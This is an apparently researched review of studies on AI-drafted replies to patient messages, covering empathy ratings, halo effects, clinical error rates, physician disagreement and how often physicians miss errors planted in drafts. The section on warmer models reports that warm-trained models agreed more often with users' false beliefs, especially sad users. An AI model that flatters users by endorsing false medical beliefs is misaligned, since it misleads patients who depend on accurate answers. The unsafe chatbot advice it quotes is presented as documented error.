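Replacing a physician's text with ChatGPT's raised empathy ratings by about one point, while replacing the chatbot label with a physician label raised them by about a third of a point or less. Ruben and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't recall the label, so the label probably mattered more in their study than it would to a patient skimming a message.

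Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, found a smaller label effect. Their 1,455 respondents, nearly all past or current patients of Duke University Health System, read replies to three invented messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect and a worry about a possible cancer on a scan. Respondents preferred the replies written by GPT-3.5 to those written by humans, by 0.30 points out of five for satisfaction, 0.28 for usefulness and 0.43 for how cared for they felt. Physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy, so respondents were not choosing between sound and unsound advice. Respondents were 0.13 points less satisfied when told that AI had written the reply than when told that a human had. This difference did not clearly vary with the seriousness of the message,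 and 78% of respondents were still satisfied when told that AI had written the reply.

Robinson and colleagues' study seems to show the same effect, but it is weaker evidence because the participants guessed who wrote each answer. Five male volunteers aged 56 to 82 read answers from urologists and chatbots. They gave the answers they thought a human wrote an average of 2.7 for empathy, and those they thought a chatbot wrote 2.1. They may have scored an answer lower because they thought a machine wrote it, or they may have guessed that a machine wrote it because it sounded cold. The second explanation is quite plausible, because their guesses were poor. They were right 59% of the time, and would have been right 67% of the time if they had always answered "human".

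Labels may matter more when readers want company in a hard moment than when they want advice. Ruben and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people felt more heard by a chatbot's reply than by a human's when they didn't know the source. Once they knew, they felt less heard by the chatbot. The words hadn't changed, so the difference came from losing the belief that a person had listened to them.

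### Satisfaction, usefulness and correct content

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, compared how laypeople and clinicians rated AI and clinician replies to 59 messages from Stanford's records. Six clinicians scored the replies for information quality and empathy, and 30 volunteers scored their satisfaction, which averaged 3.96 for the AI's replies and 3.05 for clinicians' replies. The volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's cardiology answers, while the six clinicians scored its endocrinology answers highest, so Kim and colleagues conclude that satisfaction did not necessarily match the clinicians' ratings.

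This is weak evidence that laypeople and clinicians prefer different replies. The volunteers' satisfaction was 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, a difference well within the margin of error, and the comparison covers only three specialties. Showing whether the two groups' preferences differ would require comparing their ratings reply by reply.

In other studies, ratings of empathy and quality differ more clearly. The multiple sclerosis patients who found ChatGPT slightly more empathetic than neurologists were no more satisfied with its answers. In a Chinese study of questions about autism (He and colleagues, summarized by Richter and colleagues), ChatGPT scored higher than physicians for empathy, but the evaluators found the physicians' answers a little more useful and preferred them more often (46.9% against 34.9%). In Robinson and colleagues' study, where the two urologists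 had an answer key, the chatbots scored well above the human authors for tone (3.2 against 2.4 out of five) but about the same for accuracy (4.5 against 4.6 out of six).

Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, assessed components of empathy separately rather than with a single score. Two primary care physicians read 201 drafts that GPT-3.5 had written in reply to real messages at Ohio State University. They used a standard framework for teaching doctors to communicate to note strengths and limitations in five areas. A draft could have both strengths and limitations in the same area.

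The drafts did best at building rapport, such as by thanking patients for an update or repeating their concern back to them. The physicians noted rapport-building strengths in 87 drafts and limitations in 35. For delivering information, they noted strengths in 43 drafts and limitations in 89. For example, one patient asked about donating a kidney and got information about donating blood. The drafts were also weak at responding to emotion. Nine named and validated what the patient felt, and 17 did so inadequately or not at all. These numbers are small because most messages didn't call for an emotional response, but they suggest that using courteous phrases and attending to a particular patient's distress are separate skills. A single question about empathy combines them into one score.

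GPT-3.5 had little of the patient's record, and newer models probably miss less. The distinction between courtesy and attention also applies to the newer models' replies.

### The halo hypothesis

Psychologists call it a halo effect when a good impression of one trait raises people's ratings of another. The hypothesis for medical answers is that warm, fluent text makes readers think better of the medical content. A mild halo effect would raise a kind answer's accuracy score by, for example, half a point, which would distort comparisons between authors. A more dangerous one would make readers check the answer less carefully, so that a wrong dose reaches the patient.

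Empathy and quality scores often rise together, which may reflect a halo effect or real differences between replies. In Ruben and colleagues' study, assistants who didn't know who had written the replies found more biomedical information and more reassurance in ChatGPT's, so readers may have rated those replies higher for quality because they were better. But ChatGPT's replies also scored 0.25 points higher for "quality of information" when readers thought a physician had written them, though the information was identical. This suggests that an impression of the author can affect judgments of content, at least among laypeople. It doesn't show whether warmth has the same effect.

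A direct test would keep the medical content constant and vary the warmth. Researchers could plant a known error in half of a set of answers, then write each answer in a plain version and a warm one of equal length. Clinicians would see one version of each answer, score its accuracy and mark any errors. If sound answers scored higher for accuracy in their warm versions, that would be a halo effect. If clinicians caught fewer errors in the warm versions, warmth would be lowering their scrutiny.

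Nobody seems to have run this experiment with clinicians, though several studies cover parts of it. In *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, Sorin and Klang (2026) discuss a trial by Zhang and colleagues that compared two decision support systems built on the same prediction model. One system also sensed the user's emotions and adapted its explanations, and participants rated it as more reliable and trustworthy. This is consistent with a halo effect, but clearer explanations could also explain some of the added trust. Sorin and Klang note that the trial did not test whether users made better decisions or spotted errors, and they warn that empathy may make wrong advice harder to reject.

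A warm tone seems to have less effect on experts' accuracy scores. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), answers rephrased by language models scored near the top of the scale for patient trust and emotional tone, but experts did not rate them as more accurate than physicians' own answers. The urologists in Robinson and colleagues' study and the clinicians in Pennsylvania likewise rated chatbots higher for empathy but not for accuracy. A strong halo effect should have raised the accuracy scores too. The chatbots' answers may have been less accurate, with warmth raising their scores to the physicians' level, but nothing in either study suggests this.

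The MedArena data are evidence against a strong effect of presentation, which is related to warmth, though Wu and colleagues did not measure warmth itself. When they adjusted their ranking of models for length, lists, bold text and similar features, the new scores correlated at 0.96 with the old ones, although the top places in the ranking changed.

Laypeople are at greater risk of being misled than physicians because they have less knowledge to check an answer against. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a German study by Armbruster and colleagues, patients rated ChatGPT's answers above an expert panel's for both empathy and usefulness. Physicians judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, and according to Richter and colleagues, the patients could not tell which ones. But the experts' answers included more harmful suggestions than ChatGPT's. The study also did not compare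 warm harmful answers with cold ones, so the patients may have lacked the knowledge to spot the harm regardless of tone.

*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) showed 115 laypeople 15 chatbot answers, five of them inaccurate. Participants trusted the inaccurate answers about two points less on a seven-point scale, and tone made little difference. Even so, between 11% and 36% of participants accepted each inaccurate answer as accurate. The study can't rule out a halo effect from warmth, because its tones were confident and tentative, not warm and cold, and it did not vary tone and accuracy independently.

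For some readers, warmth does the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a 2026 survey of people caring for children, 18 participants rejected any show of empathy from AI. One said familiar language made them doubt the information. Other caregivers found empathy out of place only when a question was urgent or factual. One wanted information they could trust in an emergency, not something "sounding more like a friend at a kitchen table."

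### Whether warmer models make more mistakes

A halo effect, in which an answer's warmth raises its rated quality, would do more harm if warm answers were also wrong more often. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that training five models to write more warmly raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical advice. The warm models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

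Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training itself did much of the harm. They rebuilt a larger version of the training data and added a comparison that the earlier work needed. They trained models on the same conversations with the original, unwarmed replies (neutral training), and these models got worse too. On a set of medical exam questions, a DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 68% to 58% after neutral training and to 59% after warm training. A small Llama model's accuracy fell from 59% to 57% after neutral training and to 56% after warm training.

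Making a model warmer does not necessarily make it less accurate, but careless methods can. When Shi and colleagues simply instructed the Llama model to be warm in every reply, its score on a test of medical reasoning fell from 43% to 22%. A rater who sees only the finished answer cannot tell which method was used to make the model warmer.

### Empathy as part of good care

Warmth can bias ratings, but it also matters to patients. Howcroft and colleagues cite evidence that empathic care reduces pain and distress and makes patients more satisfied. A lack of empathy can also lead people to avoid care. A rater who marks down a curt reply may therefore be noticing a real fault.

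Many of the doctors' replies in these studies were curt. Ruben and colleagues' assistants scored how hurried each reply seemed on a scale from 1 to 3, and the physicians' replies averaged 2.42, compared with 1.11 for ChatGPT's. At Stanford, the clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, about two or three short sentences, while the AI's averaged 1,471. Volunteers were more satisfied with the clinicians' longer replies than with their shorter ones, but the length of the AI's replies made no significant difference. This suggests that people marked down very short replies more than they rewarded length itself.

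It is fair to say that the doctors' replies deserved their low empathy scores and that lack of time was the cause. The scores don't show that the doctors cared less. Robinson and colleagues estimate that typing a 300-word answer, the median length of ChatGPT's in their study, takes seven or eight minutes. A physician with 20 such messages would need about two and a half hours.

It is less certain that a model's kind wording brings the benefits of empathic care. Howcroft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the differences in ratings affect patients' health. Kind wording can also make an answer clinically worse. *Large language models as sources of diabetic retinopathy patient education*, a 2026 comparison of chatbots' answers about an eye disease that can cause blindness, warns that too much reassurance may play down sudden symptoms or delay a referral. The Reddit raters'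 favorite answer about the swallowed toothpick had this fault.

Howcroft and colleagues suggest that clinicians write the reply themselves and have a model improve its tone. The medical content would then start with someone who knows the patient, and the model would handle the tone, which it does well and busy people neglect. The clinician would still have to reread the result, since a model prompted to sound kinder may add a reassurance that the clinician left out on purpose.

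## Clinical error and harm, and how far physicians agree on them

A false statement, wrong advice or missing information in a medical answer is a clinical error if it could change the patient's care. A reassurance that a model adds to a physician's reply is an error if it could persuade someone with a warning sign to stay at home, but not if it only softens the tone. A wrong date for the discovery of insulin isn't a clinical error, and neither is a clumsy sentence, unless it could make the patient misread the dose.

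### Error, severity and harm

Researchers often divide errors into commission, where the answer recommends something harmful, and omission, where it leaves out something the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) illustrate both with a simple urinary infection in *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical safety that they have since extended to 2026 models. A good plan includes a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Forgetting the urine test is an error of omission, and prescribing an opioid for the pain is an error of commission.

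In NOHARM, three physicians rate each possible action from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweigh its harms. A model should recommend anything rated 7 or more and avoid anything rated 3 or less. An error is more severe the further the action's rating is from the middle of the scale, so leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error and leaving out one rated 7 is a mild one. The researchers call an error severe only if all three physicians did.

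*Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a 2023 study of Google's early medical models, had raters estimate the severity of harm separately from its likelihood, because a severe harm may still be unlikely. The severity scale ran from no harm to death. The researchers warned that physicians often differ widely on severity, even when they know the circumstances.

A rater can judge only an answer's potential harm, meaning what might happen if a person acted on it. A wrong answer hurts a patient only if the clinician, when there is one, misses the error, the patient follows the advice, and the advice does damage. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, for example, usually does no visible damage. Potential harm is therefore much more common than actual harm, and a study that measures potential harm cannot show how often patients are hurt.

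### What physicians find when they look for errors

Physicians find many faults in models' answers when asked to look for them. In a study by Scott and colleagues, included in Hu and colleagues' review, five urologists judged GPT-3.5's replies to 100 patient messages. They considered only 47% acceptable, although they saw little potential for harm. In a study by Tailor and colleagues, from the same review, eye specialists judged 54% to 90% of GPT-4's answers appropriate as replies to patients, depending on the subspecialty.

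The best-known study of harmful drafts is *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), conducted at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer cases, each with a medical history and a patient's question, and an oncologist edited the cases until they were realistic. GPT-4 then drafted a reply to each question. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they would have sent them to a patient. They also filled in a survey about each draft. They did not know who or what had written the drafts.

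According to a statement by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, the oncologists considered the drafts safe in 82.1% of cases and fit to send without editing in 58.3%. They judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm in 7.1% of cases and death in 0.6%. The usual fault was not telling the patient to get help urgently.

These figures are percentages of 156 survey responses, not of GPT-4's replies, as the statement presents them. Each of the six oncologists assessed 26 drafts, so 56 drafts had two assessors and 44 had one. The 7.1% is 11 responses, which could refer to as few as six drafts, if both assessors saw a danger in five of them, or as many as 11. The 0.6% is one oncologist's opinion of one draft. Both figures count only the dangers that the oncologists noticed, because the researchers had no independent list of the errors in the drafts.

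The more troubling result was that the edited replies resembled GPT-4's drafts more than the replies the oncologists wrote unaided. The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. Two other physicians sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories. The oncologists writing unaided more often told the patient to come in or said what the clinician would do next, while the drafts contained more education, self-care advice and instructions for what to do if things got worse. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts in content, but they differed clearly from the oncologists' own replies.

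Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of using its text to express their own. The oncologists may instead have left useful patient education in place because deleting it would have helped nobody. Both may be true. But in the drafts that understated urgency, keeping the education is harmless only if the editor also adds the instruction to come in.

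Drafts in the same specialty have improved since. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 real messages without knowing who or what wrote them. Drafts from Epic's built-in tool averaged 2.95 out of five for quality. Drafts from two systems run by the researchers' own institution averaged 4.27 (using GPT-4.1) and 4.39 (using Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the clinicians expected to edit them much less. The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish whether the drafts were safe.

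### Unsafe answers from public chatbots

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, tested the answers people get from four free chatbots without a clinician's involvement. They typed 222 common questions, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?", into each, nearly all in the last months of 2024. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The physicians called an answer problematic if it fell below what a specialist would have written, and unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

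Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest problematic answers (21.6%), followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama 3.1 (43.2%). The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o, with Llama at 13.1%. Several answers recommended water for constipation or mucus without asking the child's age, although water can kill a young infant. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast. Between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers lacked important information, and failing to ask a question that the answer depended on was even more common.

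The same physicians scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.75 and Llama 3.38, a statistically significant difference, but their rates of unsafe answers were nearly the same. GPT-4o scored about the same as Gemini on quality and had more unsafe answers, though that difference could be due to chance. So even when physicians are looking for unsafe answers, a model's average quality score is a poor guide to how many they find.

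Draelos and colleagues had only one physician judge each answer, so some of these verdicts may reflect individual opinion. They also had no physician-written answers to compare with the models' answers. They suspect that physicians give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because physicians know the patient and can check the medical record, but nobody measured this. All four models are now well out of date.

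NOHARM reports newer results, most of them from May and June 2026. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists, so they are harder than everyday health questions. The researchers tested 20 prominent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the systems.

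In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving the dose more slowly, with preventive medicines. Gemini's advice was an error of commission, which an oncologist would probably notice. But more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are much harder to see in a well-written plan.

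Some of these omissions would not have harmed anyone. The language model that scored the answers often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which the physician asking the question might have arranged anyway. The absolute rates therefore probably overstate the danger, though comparisons between systems should be more reliable. Generalist physicians who wrote plans for the same cases scored below the leading models, even with help from GPT-5.4.

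These rates look very different from OpenAI's result, in which doctors rated 99.6% of ChatGPT for Clinicians' responses safe and accurate. The two evaluations used different cases, systems and methods. OpenAI's doctors judged each response as they read it, whereas NOHARM's specialists had listed in advance what each answer should contain, which reveals omissions better.

### The Penda Health study

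It makes little sense to say that physicians missed an error if they cannot agree on what an error is. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool there in which GPT-4o checked the clinicians' work instead of the reverse. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

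Most clinicians at Penda are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship and see patients without a doctor. As they filled in the electronic record, AI Consult checked it in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant no concern, and yellow offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Red opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge but did not have to follow.

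From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The analysis covers 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded warnings but did not display them. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as those without it. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach the others and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it.

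To count errors, the researchers showed notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits to 108 physicians from several countries, including 29 from Kenya. The physicians did not know about the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The table shows the results after the first month. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

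| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Kappa between two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 0.22 |

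These reductions are worthwhile, but the median visit record stayed open longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes).

Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The physicians saw only what the clinician had written, so they could not tell whether a missing question had been asked but not recorded. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. This could explain some of the fall in history errors, which was the largest fall of the four error types. It explains the fall in treatment errors less convincingly, since writing a longer note would not correct a wrong prescription.

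### Whether fewer rated errors meant less harm

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not have it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Korom and colleagues also found that patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they were satisfied to have been given something. Patients' behavior after a visit is an unreliable sign of whether the treatment was correct.

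Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. AI Consult had generated red warnings in both cases. One patient, a young adult with chest pain, was in the group without the tool, so the clinician could not have seen the warnings. The other was a baby with low oxygen, treated early in the study when the warnings did not always appear on screen. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to catch a mistake, including one involving a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

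*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a larger, randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Reviewers read 2,000 of the records and again preferred the work of clinicians with AI Consult. These clinicians had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. The main outcome, however, was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that did not go away. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

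Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, and the decrease appears only after adjustment for clinic and clinician. The adjustment was reasonable because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is consistent with anything from a substantial benefit to a small harm. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failure is so rare in primary care.

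The trial does not show that the rated errors were unimportant, because most primary care patients recover whether or not the clinician chose the best drug, and the harm from a missed diagnosis may take longer than 14 days to appear. But Agweyu and colleagues also looked at specific decisions, such as whether children with malnutrition were diagnosed and whether patients with fever got the right antibiotic, and found no clear improvement. Although some of these comparisons involved few patients, they make it more likely that part of what the reviewers liked was better record-keeping.

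### How often physicians agree that there is an error

To measure agreement, Korom and colleagues had two physicians independently rate 1,387 of the visits. Agreement was low, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29, even though the researchers had trained the physicians, given them an example of every score and held regular sessions for questions.

Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked labels that a model had attached to health questions. They gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because they approved nearly every label and so would have agreed most of the time by chance. This does not explain the Penda result, because errors there were common. With treatment errors in about half of the visits, a kappa of 0.22 means that two physicians gave the same verdict roughly 61%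 of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Agreement was also low outside Nairobi. In *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024), two clinicians grading replies to patients had a kappa of 0.30 for correctness and 0.27 for completeness. But their correctness scores correlated at 0.63, so they often ranked replies similarly even when they gave different scores.

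*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a particular criterion, such as recommending emergency care when needed. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so answering at random at that rate would have produced disagreement in about 35% of cases, which implies a kappa of about 0.36. Differences between individual physicians, such as how harshly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation. Most of the rest depended on the particular case in ways the researchers could not predict.

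Doctors also disagree when no language model is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75% of the time, but only 48% of the time for borderline abnormalities. When pathologists reviewed the same borderline slides months later, they repeated their own diagnosis in 53% of cases. Some of the disagreement about AI text probably arises because the same physician can judge the same text differently on another day.

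### What noisy ratings can and cannot establish

The Penda result can be trustworthy even though the physicians whose ratings produced it agreed so little. Unreliable raters can still reveal a difference between two large groups, provided that they are equally unreliable about both.

Suppose that 2,000 visits without a tool contain 600 errors and 2,000 visits with it contain 400, and that a physician flags 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the error-free visits. Without the tool, the physician flags 420 errors and 280 error-free visits, or 700 in all. With the tool, the physician flags 280 errors and 320 error-free visits, or 600 in all. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 60 between groups of this size, so the difference of 100 is good evidence that the tool helped. Two such physicians working independently would have a kappa of about 0.2, close to the kappa at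 Penda.

In this example, actual errors fell by a third, but flags fell by only a seventh. Random mistakes by raters therefore tend to make an improvement look smaller. They don't create a false improvement, but a bias could, for instance if physicians were more forgiving of longer notes.

The same physician is of little use for certifying that any one visit is free of error. In the group with the tool, the physician flags 600 visits, of which fewer than half (280) contain an error. Of the 1,400 visits the physician passes, 120 (about 9%) contain an error, compared with 20% of all visits in the group. A pass roughly halves the risk of error, but the remaining risk is too high to call the visit safe.

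If two physicians both pass a visit, the chance of an error falls further, to about 3%, assuming that they miss errors independently. They probably don't, because if one physician misses an omission, the other is likely to miss it for the same reason.

Agreement can also rise without anyone becoming more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' study, the six oncologists hardly agreed on what to include when they wrote their own replies (kappa 0.10), but they agreed more when they edited GPT-4's drafts (kappa 0.52). They all started from the same drafts, so any error they left in would have increased their agreement.

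### Errors and differences of opinion

A critic could argue that many "missed errors" are only disagreements. For example, a researcher may record a failure when a physician sends a reply without a warning the researcher thought it needed, even though other competent physicians would have done the same.

A serious objection to some of the findings above is that when only one person decides what counts as an error, the count includes that person's preferences. One physician marked down a chatbot's fertility advice for not mentioning ovulation tests. Another marked down a weight-loss answer for suggesting a cut of up to 750 calories a day, which may be too much for some women and for children. A different physician might have passed both answers.

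But most disagreement doesn't seem to come from medicine being uncertain. HealthBench's physicians had labeled some of its questions as medically ambiguous, meaning that experts could reasonably differ even with all the facts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that graders split on 13.4% of cases involving such questions, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. They split on 28.0% when the question was vague or left out something relevant. Missing information explains only part of the disagreement, however, since these labels accounted for about 3% of its variation.

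Physicians also appear to agree much more about specific actions, such as whether a patient should get a particular drug, than about the quality of treatment in a whole visit. In NOHARM, all three experts' scores fell within three adjacent points on the nine-point scale for 95.5% of the actions that they considered appropriate or inappropriate. This is a favorable estimate because it leaves out actions in the uncertain middle and because the researchers had kept only cases whose recommendations every reviewing specialist approved.

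The objection applies least to errors that a physician can check against a fact, such as the wrong drug or dose, a medicine that is dangerous in pregnancy, a statement that contradicts the patient's record, or advice to give water to a newborn. No school of medicine considers these acceptable, so a physician who approves an answer containing one has missed an error.

Physicians also tend to agree that missing an emergency is an error when the danger is plain, as with the baby whose oxygen was low. They agree less about less obvious emergencies. Physicians disagreed on HealthBench's emergency referral criteria in 25.8% of cases, a higher rate than for most other topics. Misjudged urgency was also the usual fault in the drafts that worried the oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study. Researchers who plant errors in drafts can avoid much of this disagreement by choosing ones that several physicians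 have already agreed are errors.

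## Detection of errors planted in AI-drafted messages

Once physicians agree that something is an error, researchers can plant it in a draft and see which reviewers find it. The detection rate is the share of drafts with a planted error in which the reviewer corrects or flags it. The rest are misses, so a detection rate of 30% means that reviewers missed the error in 70% of those drafts. A false alarm is a correct draft that the reviewer treats as wrong.

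To count the errors a reviewer misses, researchers need a list of errors that does not depend on that reviewer. Chen and colleagues' study of oncologists had no such list. Researchers can get one by planting the errors themselves or by having other people check the texts against a source beforehand, though the checkers' list will have gaps and mistakes.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Suppose a physician reviews four flawed drafts and 14 sound ones, fixes three of the flawed drafts and wrongly changes ten of the sound ones. The detection rate is 75%, but the false-alarm rate is 71%, so the physician can barely tell good drafts from bad. A colleague who fixes two flawed drafts and leaves every sound one alone has a lower detection rate but much better judgment. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme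 example from software that checks AI-written clinical notes. One simple checker flagged 99.0% of notes with an omission and 98.7% of notes without one.

With messages, researchers also have to look at what the reviewer changed. If a physician only adds a friendlier greeting, the edit should not count as a false alarm on a sound draft or as a detection on a flawed one.

### Twenty physicians and four flawed drafts

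Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the main planted-error study of patient messages, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The researchers, from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, recruited 20 practicing primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-generated replies to common portal messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them to fictitious patients.

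Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the significant errors in four of the 18 drafts. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine. Another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, which can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening buildup of acid in the blood.

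At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unedited. One physician found and corrected all four errors.

These errors required different kinds of checking. The misspelling was visible in the draft, although it is a clinical error only if it could lead the patient to the wrong medicine. To catch the outdated vaccine advice, a physician had to know or look up the current guidance. For the two emergencies, the physician had to read the patient's message and judge how urgent it was, because the draft read well.

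Misjudged urgency is also a realistic error to plant, since it was the usual problem in the GPT-4 drafts that worried oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* reports that wrong medical facts were less often the problem.

Biro's physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each, as Fox and colleagues point out. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), a study of an automated checker for AI-drafted replies, gives a reason to expect a lower rate for omissions. It calls them notoriously difficult because a busy clinician has to go beyond the message and think through a separate checklist. Its researchers had also expected obvious surface flaws to put clinicians off a draft while subtler errors of reasoning slipped through.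 With so few physicians and errors, Biro's study could have revealed only a large difference. Still, at least 13 of 20 of its physicians let a misspelled drug name through, which suggests that many of them were not reading closely enough for the type of error to matter.

### How many errors each physician missed

Based on these percentages, physicians missed an average of roughly 2.7 to 3.0 of the four errors. If 65% had missed each error, the average would be 4 × 0.65, or 2.6. If 75% had missed each one, it would be 3.0. The detection rates of a quarter to a third put the true average in or very near this range, and the 15 physicians who missed the ketoacidosis raise its lower end to 2.7.

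One physician caught all four errors, and the other 19 missed about three each on average. That physician probably read more carefully than the rest. If all 20 had been equally likely to catch any given error, with a chance of 25% to 35%, the probability that at least one of them would catch all four would be only about 7% to 26%.

Without review, four of the 18 messages (22%) would have gone out with errors. After physicians reviewed them, about 15% to 17% still had errors, so the review removed at most roughly a third of the errors.

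Many physicians who missed an error had edited the draft. For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 physicians missed the error, of whom seven to nine sent the draft unedited. The other four to eight changed something else but left the error in place. A hospital that treats every edited draft as checked would count these drafts as successfully reviewed.

With only 20 participants, the estimated miss rates are very uncertain. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among similar physicians is 43% to 82%. If 15 of 20 miss it, the interval is 53% to 89%. These intervals overlap too much to tell which of the four errors was hardest to spot. But even the lower ends are high miss rates for emergencies, so it is fairly safe to conclude that physicians often miss such errors.

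The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling physicians. They would be just as wide if the four errors had been unusually subtle or unusually obvious. Four errors are also a very small sample of everything that can go wrong in a message, and recruiting a thousand physicians would not make that sample any larger. A study with 40 different errors, each seen by a few physicians, would provide much better evidence about messages in general.

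### Trust in the drafts

After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Nearly all (95%) found the drafts helpful, and 80% said the drafts reduced mental workload.

Of the 20 physicians, 19 had sent at least one error and 15 considered the drafts safe, so at least 14 did both. By the same reasoning, at least 17 sent an error and trusted the AI.

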